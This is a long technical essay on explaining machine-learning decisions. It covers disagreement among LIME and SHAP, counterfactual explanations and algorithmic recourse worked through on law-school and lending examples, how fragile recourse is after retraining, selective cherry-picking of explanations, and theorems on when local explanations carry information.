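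One test used a neural network that predicts COMPAS risk scores from seven facts about a defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the two methods ranked several defendants' features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a network that sorts news stories by topic. When Krishna and colleagues compared each method's top 11 words, most pairs put fewer than 10% of them in the same position. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored the same patches and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). The correlation between two gradient methods that scored individual pixels was 0.001.

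Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, but it becomes a problem when somebody has to act on one of them. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another group, 13 people from universities and 12 from industry, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. When KernelSHAP conflicted with another method, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time, although nothing in the experiment indicated that it was more accurate for those predictions.

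An organisation that must explain its decisions could exploit this freedom by reporting whichever explanation looks best. Krishna and colleagues note that earlier research also showed that a model's owner can deliberately shape such explanations.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. Users would see fewer contradictions, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

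### Forty-eight variants and a regional alternative

The 2025 survey by Knab and colleagues lists 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which address stability. Some avoid random copies. DLIME, for example, uses real training cases that resemble the input, so it gives the same answer every time. But Visani and colleagues point out that it may approximate the model badly where there are few such cases.

It is hard to tell which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the methods they covered, and many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME. They also found no agreed standard for evaluation, so researchers can report only the measures on which their method does well.

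Amoukou and Brunel argue that the problem is more fundamental than noise or badly chosen settings. They think an explanation of one prediction should assign no importance to a feature that played no part in it. They tested LIME and SHAP on an artificial model with six independent features. The model adds x₁ and x₂ if x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ and x₄ if x₆ is positive, so two of those four features are irrelevant to any given prediction.

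Leaving aside x₆, they checked whether each method's top two features were the two that the model had added. LIME was right 53% of the time and SHAP 41%. Picking two of the five remaining features at random would be right 40% of the time. The SHAP values were exact, so more computation would not have helped.

For example, suppose an applicant to the example lender has an income of 65 and a debt of 12. The lender approves, since it ignores debt once income reaches 60. With the same reference applicant as before, SHAP gives income +0.5 and debt −0.5. Debt gets a negative share because SHAP also counts the order in which debt changes first, while income is still at the reference value of 50. At that income, the lender refuses an applicant with a debt of 12. The −0.5 correctly reflects how the lender's rule treats debt at an income of 50, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know whether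 debt affected this decision.

Amoukou and Brunel propose R-LOCO, a method that measures how much worse the prediction for each case becomes when a model can't use a given feature. It then groups cases with similar patterns and gives every case in a group the same average scores. R-LOCO picked the right features 97% of the time on the first artificial model and 67% on a more complicated one, where LIME and SHAP both scored 44%.

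These models have sharply separated regions, which suits a method that looks for regions, so Amoukou and Brunel advise caution in extending the results to other kinds of model. On real diabetes data, removing the features that R-LOCO ranked highest harmed predictions more than removing those chosen by the other methods. On Californian housing data, R-LOCO was best for the top three features, and another regional method was slightly better after that. R-LOCO's scores also have no direction, so a refused applicant could learn from them that debt mattered, but not whether it helped or hurt.

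### Unstable explanations as debugging tools

Defenders of these methods reply that an explanation can be useful without being definitive. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* takes no position on the true value of local explanations, but treats them as signals for developers to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. A developer who sees LIME highlight the header word "Posting" when explaining a classifier of religious posts can delete the word, retrain the model and test it on new data. If the model wasn't relying on the word, they have lost a little time. If LIME misses the word on one post, it may highlight it on the next.

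Zhang and colleagues give some support to this view. They had no access to COMPAS, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk categories and ran LIME 50 times on each of two high-risk defendants. The same five features kept appearing for both, including race and age. They concluded that COMPAS probably uses demographic information and that its fairness deserves further investigation. The call for investigation is safer than the claim about demographic information, because LIME was explaining the random forest rather than COMPAS. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS applies here too.

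Repeating LIME is an easy precaution, since a feature that appears in only some runs deserves less trust. But a feature can appear repeatedly and still be the wrong one, as the sorting features did in Zhang and colleagues' artificial data. A developer can catch such an error by changing the width or testing the model directly, but a refused applicant usually gets one explanation, from one run with settings somebody else chose, and cannot query the model again.

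## Counterfactual explanations, worked through on law-school grades

LIME's weights show which features mattered in cases like a refused applicant's, but not how much any of them would have to change for the applicant to be approved. A counterfactual explanation does show this. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refused a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000.

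Wachter and colleagues set out three aims for an explanation: to help a person understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a better decision next time. A counterfactual that tells a refused loan applicant what income would have been enough can do all of this. The applicant learns that their income was too low. If the bank has the wrong income on file, they can contest the refusal, and if the figure is right, they know what to aim for. They don't have to understand the model, and the bank doesn't have to disclose it. Wachter and colleagues therefore thought that counterfactuals could serve the purposes of European data protection law without exposing companies' trade secrets.

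### Finding the nearest change

Many different changes could reverse a decision, so the method looks for the smallest. Training a neural network means holding the data fixed and adjusting the network's weights until its outputs match the labels. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output matches a target:

argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) ]

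Here x is the person's data, x′ the altered data, f the model, y′ the desired output and d a measure of distance. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the person's actual data. The search solves for x′, raises λ to increase the penalty for missing the target, and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. It can get stuck on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so it starts from several random points and keeps the best result.

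The distance adds up the changes to all the features, after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ over features k of |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median gap between people's values and the median value. If five past applicants had incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 200, the median is 40, the gaps are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 160, and the MAD is 10. The standard deviation of the same incomes is about 67, mostly because of the income of 200. Dividing by the MAD makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely between people.

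This distance also favours explanations that change few features. If it squared each change, two changes of 1 would give a distance of 2 and a single change of 2 would give 4, so the search would spread small changes over many features. With absolute values, both give 2. Spreading the change no longer reduces the distance, so the search tends to put the whole change into whichever feature moves the output most per unit of distance. "Your exam score would need to be 34" is much easier to understand than small adjustments to twenty features.

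### Five law students

Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a law-school dataset often used in fairness research because models trained on it tend to be biased against Black students. They trained a small neural network, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and 941 weights, to predict students' first-year grades from their race, grade average before law school and entrance exam score. A predicted score of 0 is average. For five students, they searched for changes to these inputs that would make the network predict exactly 0, and they repeated the search with three distance measures.

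Each cell below gives the earlier grade average, then the exam score, and notes any change of race.

| Student | Predicted score | Actual values | Squared distance | Squared distance, scaled by standard deviation | Absolute distance, scaled by MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (white) | 0.17 | 3.1; 39.0 | 1.5; 38.4 | 3.0; 34.0 | 3.1; 34.0 |
| 2 (white) | 0.54 | 3.7; 48.0 | −1.6; 45.9 | 3.5; 33.1 | 3.7; 32.4 |
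| 3 (Black) | −0.77 | 3.3; 28.0 | 5.3; 28.9; white | 3.4; 33.4; white | 3.3; 33.5; white |
| 4 (Black) | −0.83 | 2.4; 28.5 | 4.8; 29.4; white | 2.6; 35.7; white | 2.4; 35.8; white |
| 5 (white) | −0.57 | 2.7; 18.3 | 8.4; 20.6 | 2.9; 34.1 | 2.7; 34.9 |

The plain squared distance gives absurd answers, such as a grade average of −1.6 or 8.4. It counts a two-point change equally in both features, although grade averages span only a few points and exam scores span dozens. Scaling by the standard deviation brings the grades into a normal range. Scaling by the MAD instead leaves the grades unchanged, and student 5's explanation is that an exam score of 34.9 would have produced an average prediction.

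The dataset codes race as 0 or 1, but the search at first treated it as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, and kept the nearer result, which the table shows.

Under every distance measure, the counterfactuals for both Black students changed their race to white. Changing race adds to the distance, so the search would have kept race the same if changing it hadn't helped reach the target score. The network's predictions for these two students therefore depended on their race. The students' actual data also suggest this, since student 3 had better grades and a much better exam score than student 5 but a lower predicted score.

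As Wachter and colleagues say, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. No white student's counterfactual changed their race, although the same network made all five predictions. Student 5 needed a higher score, and becoming Black would have lowered it. A feature can even decide a case without appearing in the explanation. Suppose a lender approves men with an income of at least 40 and women with at least 45. A woman who earns 44 would hear that she needed an income of 45, which is true, but a man with her income would have got the loan. Wachter and colleagues expect statistical analysis of many decisions to be better at finding systematic bias.

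### The lender's refusal, explained by a counterfactual

The example lender refused an applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 12. Suppose the MAD among its past applicants is 10 for income and 4 for debt.

| Income | Debt | Distance | Features changed | Lender's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 | 2 | Approve |
| 60 | 12 | 2.2 | 1 | Approve |
| 40 | 12 | 0.2 | 1 | Refuse |
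| 38 | 0 | 3.0 | 1 | Refuse |

The nearest counterfactual is an income of 40 with a debt of 10. Unlike LIME's equal weights for income and debt, this is a combination the lender would approve, but the applicant has to take the two figures together. If their income stays at 38, the lender would still refuse the loan even if they paid off the whole debt.

A method that counts changed features would instead recommend an income of 60, because that is a single change, even though it is three times as far away.

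### From changed numbers to real actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that such advice is useful only if several assumptions hold, and that people rarely check them. One is that each change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Their example is a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant told only that they need a higher income might take a better-paid job, unaware that the lender may refuse them again because their length of employment has reset. If they wait for a raise instead, both features improve, so a smaller raise than the explanation states may be enough.

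*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) illustrates this problem with a bank that grants a loan if salary plus five times savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000. If only one feature changes, they need a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings, and $85,000 plus five times $28,000 is exactly $225,000. The $25,000 raise in the counterfactual is therefore two and a half times as large as necessary.

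Following the advice can also have side effects that cancel its benefit. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers who learn that a rice paddy at a higher altitude would yield more. Moving uphill also lowers the temperature, so the predicted yield may not improve.

Some counterfactuals describe inputs that could never occur. When researchers run much the same search on a photograph, they often get a picture that looks unchanged to a person but receives a completely different label, because the altered picture lies just outside the range of real photographs. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close.

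Barocas and colleagues also question the use of training data to compare features. An extra year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two could give the same person different advice. Similarly, if the example lender's MAD were 30 for income and 2 for debt, the combined change would lie at a distance of 1.07 and an income of 60 at 0.73, so the recommendation would switch although neither the rule nor the applicant had changed. Applicants care about the money, time and effort a change requires, which differ from person to person. To account for these differences, a lender would have to learn about applicants' health, families and plans, which would invade their privacy.

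The advice also doesn't account for the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in the old one just because a lender rewards long employment.

Finally, Barocas and colleagues list three properties that the model may lack. First, its answers may not improve steadily as an applicant's figures rise. If it favours people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, an applicant can stay too long and lose the advantage. Second, its outcome may not be a simple yes or no. The changes that earn a loan at a high interest rate may differ from those that earn one at a low rate, and the lender chooses which to describe. Third, the model may change while the applicant acts on the explanation.

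### Choosing which reason to give

An applicant normally receives one counterfactual out of many. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* describes an applicant from an Australian credit dataset for whom ten counterfactual algorithms gave widely varying explanations.

A company can exploit this choice. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender called Bob who tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she needed to earn up to €10,000 more and work two more years. This is true, but Bob's model would also have accepted her if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few features as possible, so he should have given Alice the explanation about her sex, but he withheld it.

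Hinns and colleagues then used a standard dataset called Adult to test whether an auditor could catch someone like Bob. The provider generated ten candidate explanations per person and avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status, but said his only criterion was the fewest changes. The auditor had the provider's code and could rerun everything. The auditor found nothing in the first ten cases, because each chosen explanation had as few changes as any other candidate. In eight of the first 100 cases, another candidate had fewer changes, so the auditor could tell that the provider had not followed his stated rule.

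Most auditors would have less access than that, and the quality of the explanations would do little to help them detect selective ones. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, and in 25 of them the run that avoided sensitive features needed fewer changes on average, because the search was random and stopped at the first counterfactual it found. A provider can also look at the candidates first and then announce a criterion that favours the one they want. Hinns and colleagues recommend standard, reproducible procedures because selective explanations are so hard to detect afterwards.

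### Advice that fails after retraining

In the lender example, the nearest counterfactual is an income of 40 and a debt of 10, which lies exactly on the decision boundary. If the lender raises its minimum income to 41 while the applicant is paying off debt, it will refuse them again even though they did everything it advised. Nearest counterfactuals generally lie at or close to the boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary can invalidate them.

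Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, made the first measurements of this effect. They trained a model on one dataset, generated recourse for the people it rejected, trained the same type of model on newer or corrected data, and calculated the share of recommendations that no longer worked, which ranged from 0% to 100%. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, the method of Wachter and colleagues failed for 98% of people when the model was a logistic regression (a linear formula that predicts a probability), but for only 0.1% when it was the larger of two neural networks. Both models were at least 94% accurate in both years, so their accuracy did not indicate how often the recommendations would fail.

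Rawal and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that recourse that requires smaller changes is more likely to fail, so methods that minimise the size of the change make recourse less reliable. Some of the team's tests were harsh, though. One replaced a model trained on 129 pupils in Jordan with a model trained on 122 in Kuwait, a much bigger shift than a lender's routine update.

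Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, measured more systematically how often counterfactuals still work after a model changes. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of every network. The alterations included different random starting weights, resampled data, a few wrong labels, a different architecture and slightly shifted weights. Counterfactuals from the method of Wachter and colleagues still worked on 68% of the altered networks for breast cancer data, 60% for wine quality, 59% for diabetes and 52% for HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit.

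The altered networks differed little from the originals. Even the most disruptive alteration, retraining on resampled data, changed only 4.9% of predictions on test cases. An applicant who follows the nearest counterfactual ends up close to the decision boundary, where such networks are most likely to disagree, so a model update that hardly affects other people can easily reverse that applicant's approval.

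Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company whose screening model scores job applicants higher for activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Rejected applicants learn that more activity would help, and many use tools that generate it automatically. Activity then stops predicting skill, the company refits its model, and the new model rejects the applicants who used the tools. Advice to get a master's degree would probably keep working, because studying for it makes people better at the job.

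In a simulation based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed standard counterfactuals fell by nearly 80% after König and colleagues refitted the model. They had deliberately made it easy to change a feature that does not cause good grades, so the drop shows how severe the problem can be, not how common it is. When they recommended only changes to causes of good grades, the acceptance rate stayed the same.

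### What the remedies cost

One response is to give people several counterfactuals and let them choose. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, developed a method called DiCE that searches for a whole set, c₁ to cₖ, at once. It minimises this sum:

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ · diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

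The first two terms reward counterfactuals that reach the desired outcome y and stay close to the person's data x. The last term rewards differences among the counterfactuals, so a larger λ₂ gives people more varied options but can make each option more demanding.

A varied set of explanations also reveals more of the model. If the example lender offered its applicant both "income 40 and debt 10" and "income 60", the applicant could pick the easier route but would also see every number in the lender's rule. Barocas and colleagues expect companies to resist explanations that give away their models.

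A causal method searches for the action that takes the least effort and accounts for its side effects. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old man in German credit data who wanted to borrow $1,938. The nearest counterfactual made him six years older. Their method's solution was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which took 42% less effort by their measure. Across 50 refused applicants, actions taken from ordinary counterfactuals required more effort on average than those from the causal method, by 39% with a logistic regression and 65% with a decision tree.

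These savings depend on knowing what causes what. Karimi and colleagues assumed a causal diagram and fitted linear formulas to it, and an error in either could produce bad advice. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causality out, because accurate causal models are difficult to build and hard to explain to the public. They also pointed out that a person checking their file for mistakes doesn't need a causal model, since a wrong entry for income has no effect on the entry for debt.

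Causal advice also may not hold after the model is retrained. In the German credit test by Rawal and colleagues, 96% of causal recommendations failed with a random forest, though none failed with a logistic regression. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim write in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) that earlier methods assume a person's unrecorded circumstances are the same at both decisions. Their own method allows these circumstances to change, but it works best with records of the same people before and after they acted on the advice.

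Robust methods recommend a change that should still work after the model changes. The example applicant could aim for an income of 45 and a debt of 8, and would still qualify if the lender raised the minimum income to 45 or cut the debt limit to 8. But the distance grows from 0.7 to 1.7, and the extra effort is unnecessary if the lender never changes its rule.

In the benchmark by Kostrzewa and Zięba, 97% to 100% of the recommendations from the three most reliable methods remained valid on the altered networks. On the HELOC data, these methods required average changes of 0.92 to 1.37 MADs per feature, compared with 0.44 for the method of Wachter and colleagues. But a larger change is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. The APΔS method needed only 0.36 MADs on HELOC, and 95% of its recommendations remained valid. On breast cancer data, just 11% remained valid when the network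 was retrained from new random weights, because the method protects only against small shifts in a network's weights.

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR as the first method of this kind. Its recommendations are meant to hold under the worst shift within a set limit. For complicated models, ROAR relies on a LIME surrogate. On the wine data, 27% of its recommendations failed even on the original network, before any shift, which may reflect errors in the surrogate. *RecourseBench* (2026), a project that reruns published methods, reproduced only 36 of 72 ROAR measurements to within 15% of the original figures. The success rates mostly matched, but the costs often did not.

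According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant reached an income of 40 and a debt of 10, the lender would have to approve the loan even if its minimum income had since risen to 41. The applicant would need no safety margin, and the lender would bear the risk of lending to someone its new model would refuse. The lender would also have to approve an applicant who cut their debt to 10 by moving 2 of it to a relative.

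## A theorem on when explanations of complex models carry no information

Researchers have responded to the faults of LIME and of counterfactuals with dozens of improved methods. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked whether a better method could ever be enough. They suspected that a model has useful local explanations for every input only if the model is already simple. To prove anything of the kind, they needed an exact definition of "useful". They settled on a modest one: from the explanation, a person should learn something about the model that the prediction had not already revealed. A later revision has the title *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*

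### Defining an informative explanation

The definition starts from what the person already knows about the model. They may know that it is a decision tree with at most three levels of questions, or only that its output changes continuously with its input. The function class F is the set of all functions the model could be, given this knowledge. The actual model is f, and the input to be explained is x₀.

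Once the person sees the prediction, they can rule out every function that gives a different output at x₀. These functions remain:

F_predict = { g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) }

The person then receives an explanation, E(f, x₀), and can also rule out every function that would have received a different one:

F_explain = { g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀) }

If the two sets are the same, the explanation is trivial. For example, a lender's explanation that "the model refused you because its answer was no" is perfectly faithful to the model but rules out nothing. An explanation that somebody made up without looking at the model also rules out nothing.

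Ruling out a few functions tells us little if the remaining ones can still give any answers on other inputs. Günther and colleagues therefore add a test based on random samples of other inputs. An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample on which the functions in F_explain cannot produce every pattern of answers that the functions in F_predict can. If it is uninformative, then for practically any finite group of other applicants, every combination of answers that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

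Explaining a decision tree by its gradient, the list of the output's slopes for each feature, illustrates the difference between trivial and uninformative explanations. For the example lender's refused applicant (income 38, debt 12), one more euro of income or debt changes nothing, so both slopes are zero. The slopes of any other tree are also zero, unless one of its boundaries runs exactly through this applicant's figures. The explanation rules out those trees, so it isn't trivial. But it is uninformative, because each of them has a nearly identical tree, with the boundary moved by a fraction of a cent, that gives the same answers on any sample and isn't ruled out.

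The 2025 version of the paper used a stricter test, based on a quantity called Rademacher complexity. Toss a coin for each of n random inputs to give it a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, then find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels:

Rₙ(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ]

The average is over many samples and coin tosses. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit any labels scores 1, and a more limited class scores less. An explanation passes if Rₙ(F_explain) is smaller than Rₙ(F_predict), and any explanation that passes this test also passes the newer test.

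### The results, method by method

The table covers gradients, SHAP, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a rule that covers the explained case, reported with the share of covered cases that get the same answer. For example, "The lender refuses everyone with an income below 40" is an anchor without exceptions, while "The lender refuses people with an income below 60" has exceptions because the lender approves some of them who have low debts.

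| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function (one with a slope at every point); any polynomial | a linear formula; a function whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | a tree of any depth; a generalised additive model built from such trees | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
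| Anchor without exceptions | – | a tree of any depth |
| Ordinary counterfactual | a tree of any depth; any continuous function | a tree of limited depth; a function whose output changes at a limited rate |
| Provably nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth; any continuous function |

The result for generalised additive models is surprising, because SHAP seems well suited to them. A feature's SHAP value is exactly the height of its curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height. But people can interpret such a model because they can see the whole curves, and SHAP gives them only one point on each. If the curves can be as jagged as a deep tree allows, people can't infer anything about the rest of a curve from that point.

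What a counterfactual reveals depends on its being the nearest one. Suppose the applicant is told only that the lender would have approved them with an income of 60. They will assume that 61 would also be enough, which is true for this lender, but they are relying on their own belief that more income never hurts. The counterfactual itself gives the lender's decision for only one profile, which a random sample of applicants will almost never include.

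A guarantee that the counterfactual is the nearest one adds a great deal of information. The lender's nearest approved profile, an income of 40 with a debt of 10, was at a distance of 0.7 in the units of the earlier example. If the applicant knows that nothing nearer would work, they know that the lender refuses everyone within that distance, such as a person with an income of 42 and a debt of 11. Other applicants may well fall within that distance, so the guarantee rules out some patterns of answers to real applicants. Practical search methods, including that of Wachter and colleagues, seldom come with such a guarantee. Finding the nearest counterfactual among those that change one feature is not enough, because other applicants hardly ever match the first one in all features but one.

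### A bump too small to notice

The proof for gradients is easiest to follow with a single feature. Suppose a model's score depends only on income. At an income of 38,000 euros, the score is 0.30 and the explanation gives a slope of 0.02, so the score seems to rise by 0.02 for every extra thousand euros.

Now take a rival curve, g, that also passes through 0.30 at an income of 38 but has a slope of −0.05 there. Under g, a slightly higher income lowers the score, so the explanation appears to have eliminated it. Draw any number of other incomes at random, and say the closest to 38 is 38.4. Then change g as follows:

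g̃(x) = g(x) + (1/k) · sin(0.07k(x − 38)) · φ(x)

Here φ is a smooth function that equals 1 at an income of 38 and falls to 0 before income reaches 37.6 or 38.4. The 0.07 is the gap between the two slopes, and k is any large number. At 38 the sine is zero, so the score is still 0.30. The added term has a slope of 0.07 there for any k, so the new slope is −0.05 + 0.07 = 0.02, the slope given in the explanation. The added term never exceeds 1/k, or 0.001 if k is 1,000. At every sampled income φ is zero, so g̃ equals g.

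The explanation therefore fits g̃, which gives the same answers on the whole sample as g, the model the explanation seemed to rule out. The same construction works for any rival model and almost any sample, so the slope does not rule out any pattern of answers.

Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so asking for more doesn't help. With a thousand explained applicants, the rival needs a thousand tiny bumps, each narrow enough to avoid the others and the sample. The one exception they mention is overlapping anchors, because two rules that each have exceptions can combine into one that has none.

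The bump is impossible if the slope can't change quickly. Suppose the applicant knows that the slope changes by at most 0.001 for each thousand euros of income. The slope is 0.02 at an income of 38, so it must stay positive until 58, and the score at 48 must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. A limit on the curve's steepness would not rule out the bump, because a bump can bend abruptly without being steep. Knowing that the model stays very close to a straight line doesn't help either if it may have tiny wiggles, because the slope at one point could be the slope of a wiggle.

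SHAP needs a different proof because it takes distant inputs into account. For the applicant with an income of 38 and a debt of 12, the SHAP values depend on the model's average output and on its answers for profiles with an income of exactly 38 or a debt of exactly 12. If the features are measured finely enough, nobody in a random sample has either. A tree of unlimited depth can put each sampled person in a separate tiny box, give that box any answer, and then adjust its answers in an unused region to restore the average. A tree of limited depth has a limited number of boxes, and some samples use all of them, leaving none for correcting the average.

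### Where this leaves LIME

Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximate gradient and expect many of their results to extend to gradients averaged over a small neighbourhood. LIME's neighbourhood can be wide, so the bump argument doesn't transfer directly, but a simpler argument leads to the same conclusion. One run of LIME depends on the model's outputs for a finite number of altered copies, say 5,000. A flexible enough function can match all 5,000 outputs and still produce any outputs at all for a sample of other people, so LIME's weights can't rule those outputs out.

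LIME's surrogate makes a prediction for everyone in the neighbourhood. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) point out in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* that such an explanation can be trustworthy only if the simple formula matches the model in the region it is supposed to cover. Someone who receives a list of weights cannot check this. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME recovers a model's slopes, up to a factor for each feature, but their proof is for linear black boxes, where LIME is hardly needed.

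### Guessing from SHAP values, and advice that jumps

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues had already proved, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), that explanations can fail at more specific tasks, such as showing how a model behaves near an input, for instance whether a slightly higher income would raise the score. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, and linear if its explanation of two models added together is the sum of its explanations of each. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the explained one. If the model comes from even a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, inferences from these methods about its behaviour near an input can be no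 better than random guesses.

This is how SHAP produced the misleading value of −0.5 for debt for the example applicant with an income of 65. The value reflected how the lender treats debt at a much lower income, where a model can behave differently than it does near the applicant.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that plain gradients succeed at this task if the change in question is small enough. This is consistent with the result on gradients above, because that result concerns a random sample of other people, none of whom will be close enough for the gradient to reveal anything certain about them.

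As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest deciding exactly what you want to know, then querying the model until you have the answer. A developer can do this, with as many queries as necessary, but a refused applicant can't query the model at all.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, for any reasonable measure of what people want, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method can both provide recourse and be robust. An explanation provides recourse if it points in a direction that leads to a good enough outcome within the distance a person can manage. It is robust if a small change in the person's data never changes it abruptly, so that similar people get similar advice.

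A model as simple as f(x) = x² is enough for the proof. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. When x is above 0.75, only increasing it works, so the explanation must be positive. When x is below −0.75, only decreasing it works, so the explanation must be negative. If the explanation varies continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere between these two points, where it doesn't tell the person which way to move even though both directions work.

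Counterfactuals always provide recourse if any is within reach, so they cannot always be robust. For the example lender, the nearest approved profile to an income of 38 and a debt of 17.9 is an income of 40 and a debt of 10. If the debt is 18.1 instead, the nearest approved profile is an income of 60 with the debt unchanged. A €200 difference in debt leads to completely different advice because the lender has two separate routes to approval. Fokkema and colleagues prove that nearest counterfactuals are robust and provide recourse if the approved region is convex, which means that a straight line between any two approved profiles never leaves it. The region would be convex if the lender dropped the second route.

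Methods that assign weights can fail to provide recourse. Fokkema and colleagues tested several on a model that accepts a profile photo if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. A darker background would have got one rejected photo accepted, but LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods each gave every pixel the same weight. For the gradient methods that weight was zero, because the person and background were equally bright and a squared difference has no slope when the difference is zero.

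When the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and accept the jumps. They also suggest giving people the full set of directions that would work, which can change gradually even where a single recommendation jumps. The two applicants with debts of 17.9 and 18.1 would then both see both routes to a loan.

### How far the theorem reaches

In the 2025 version of their paper, Günther and colleagues conclude that unless a developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability, "current local post-hoc explanations are meaningless". They find it hard to imagine that such explanations would satisfy Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. How far their conclusion holds depends on who is using the explanation and for what.

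Under the theorems, an explanation is informative only if it makes some pattern of answers impossible; making a pattern unlikely is not enough. A smooth curve is usually far more plausible than one with a tiny bump at exactly the income someone asked about, because nothing in ordinary training puts a bump there. Trained models may be much smoother than their class allows. If so, a slope is decent evidence, though not proof, of how the model treats similar applicants.

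But we can't safely assume that real models are smooth. Halving LIME's width reversed the sign of many of its weights for Amoukou and Brunel's credit model, so the model's behaviour around the applicant depended heavily on the size of the region examined. An auditor must also be cautious because a company with something to hide chooses both the model and the explanation method. The auditor therefore needs conclusions that hold even for an awkward model, which is the standard used in the theorems.

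Developers need less from an explanation. Günther and colleagues accept explanations as aids to exploration and debugging, where a false lead does little harm. LIME's highlighting of the word "Posting" gave Ribeiro and colleagues a hypothesis to test, although it did not prove that the newsgroup classifier would fail elsewhere.

The theorems also concern tabular data, so they don't cover the wolf and husky example. Even for tables, the negative results assume that features vary continuously, so that two people never have exactly the same value. The proof for SHAP relies on this assumption, and columns such as "number of children" or "owns a home" break it. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative when the model is constant within each cell of a known grid, a setting closer to a table of rounded figures.

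The positive results also call for caution, because an explanation counts as informative if it excludes even one pattern of answers on some sample, however rarely such a sample comes up. The definition doesn't specify what the person has learned or how they could work it out. Calling an explanation uninformative is therefore a strong claim, but an almost useless explanation could still count as informative.

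### Adding a bound to the explanation

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever supplies an explanation should also report a limit on the model's complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the greatest rate at which its slopes can change. The limit can apply to only part of the model. A lender could report the slopes at the applicant's figures, along with a radius r and a number δ, and guarantee that the slopes at any two points within r of those figures differ by at most δ times the distance between the points. Gradients then become informative, even if the slopes can change arbitrarily fast outside that radius, provided the slopes there are limited in size.

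In the single-feature example, with a slope of 0.02 and a limit of 0.001 on how fast the slope changes, the applicant knows that the score keeps rising for the next €20,000 of income. If the limit were 1, the explanation would still be informative by the definition, but the applicant could count on a rising score for only the next €20. The applicant also has to trust the limit, or rely on an auditor with enough access to check it. A lender whose model's slope changes too fast for any useful guarantee would have to train a smoother model, which might predict less well.

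## Pneumonia risk and credit scoring: what a readable model costs on tables of data

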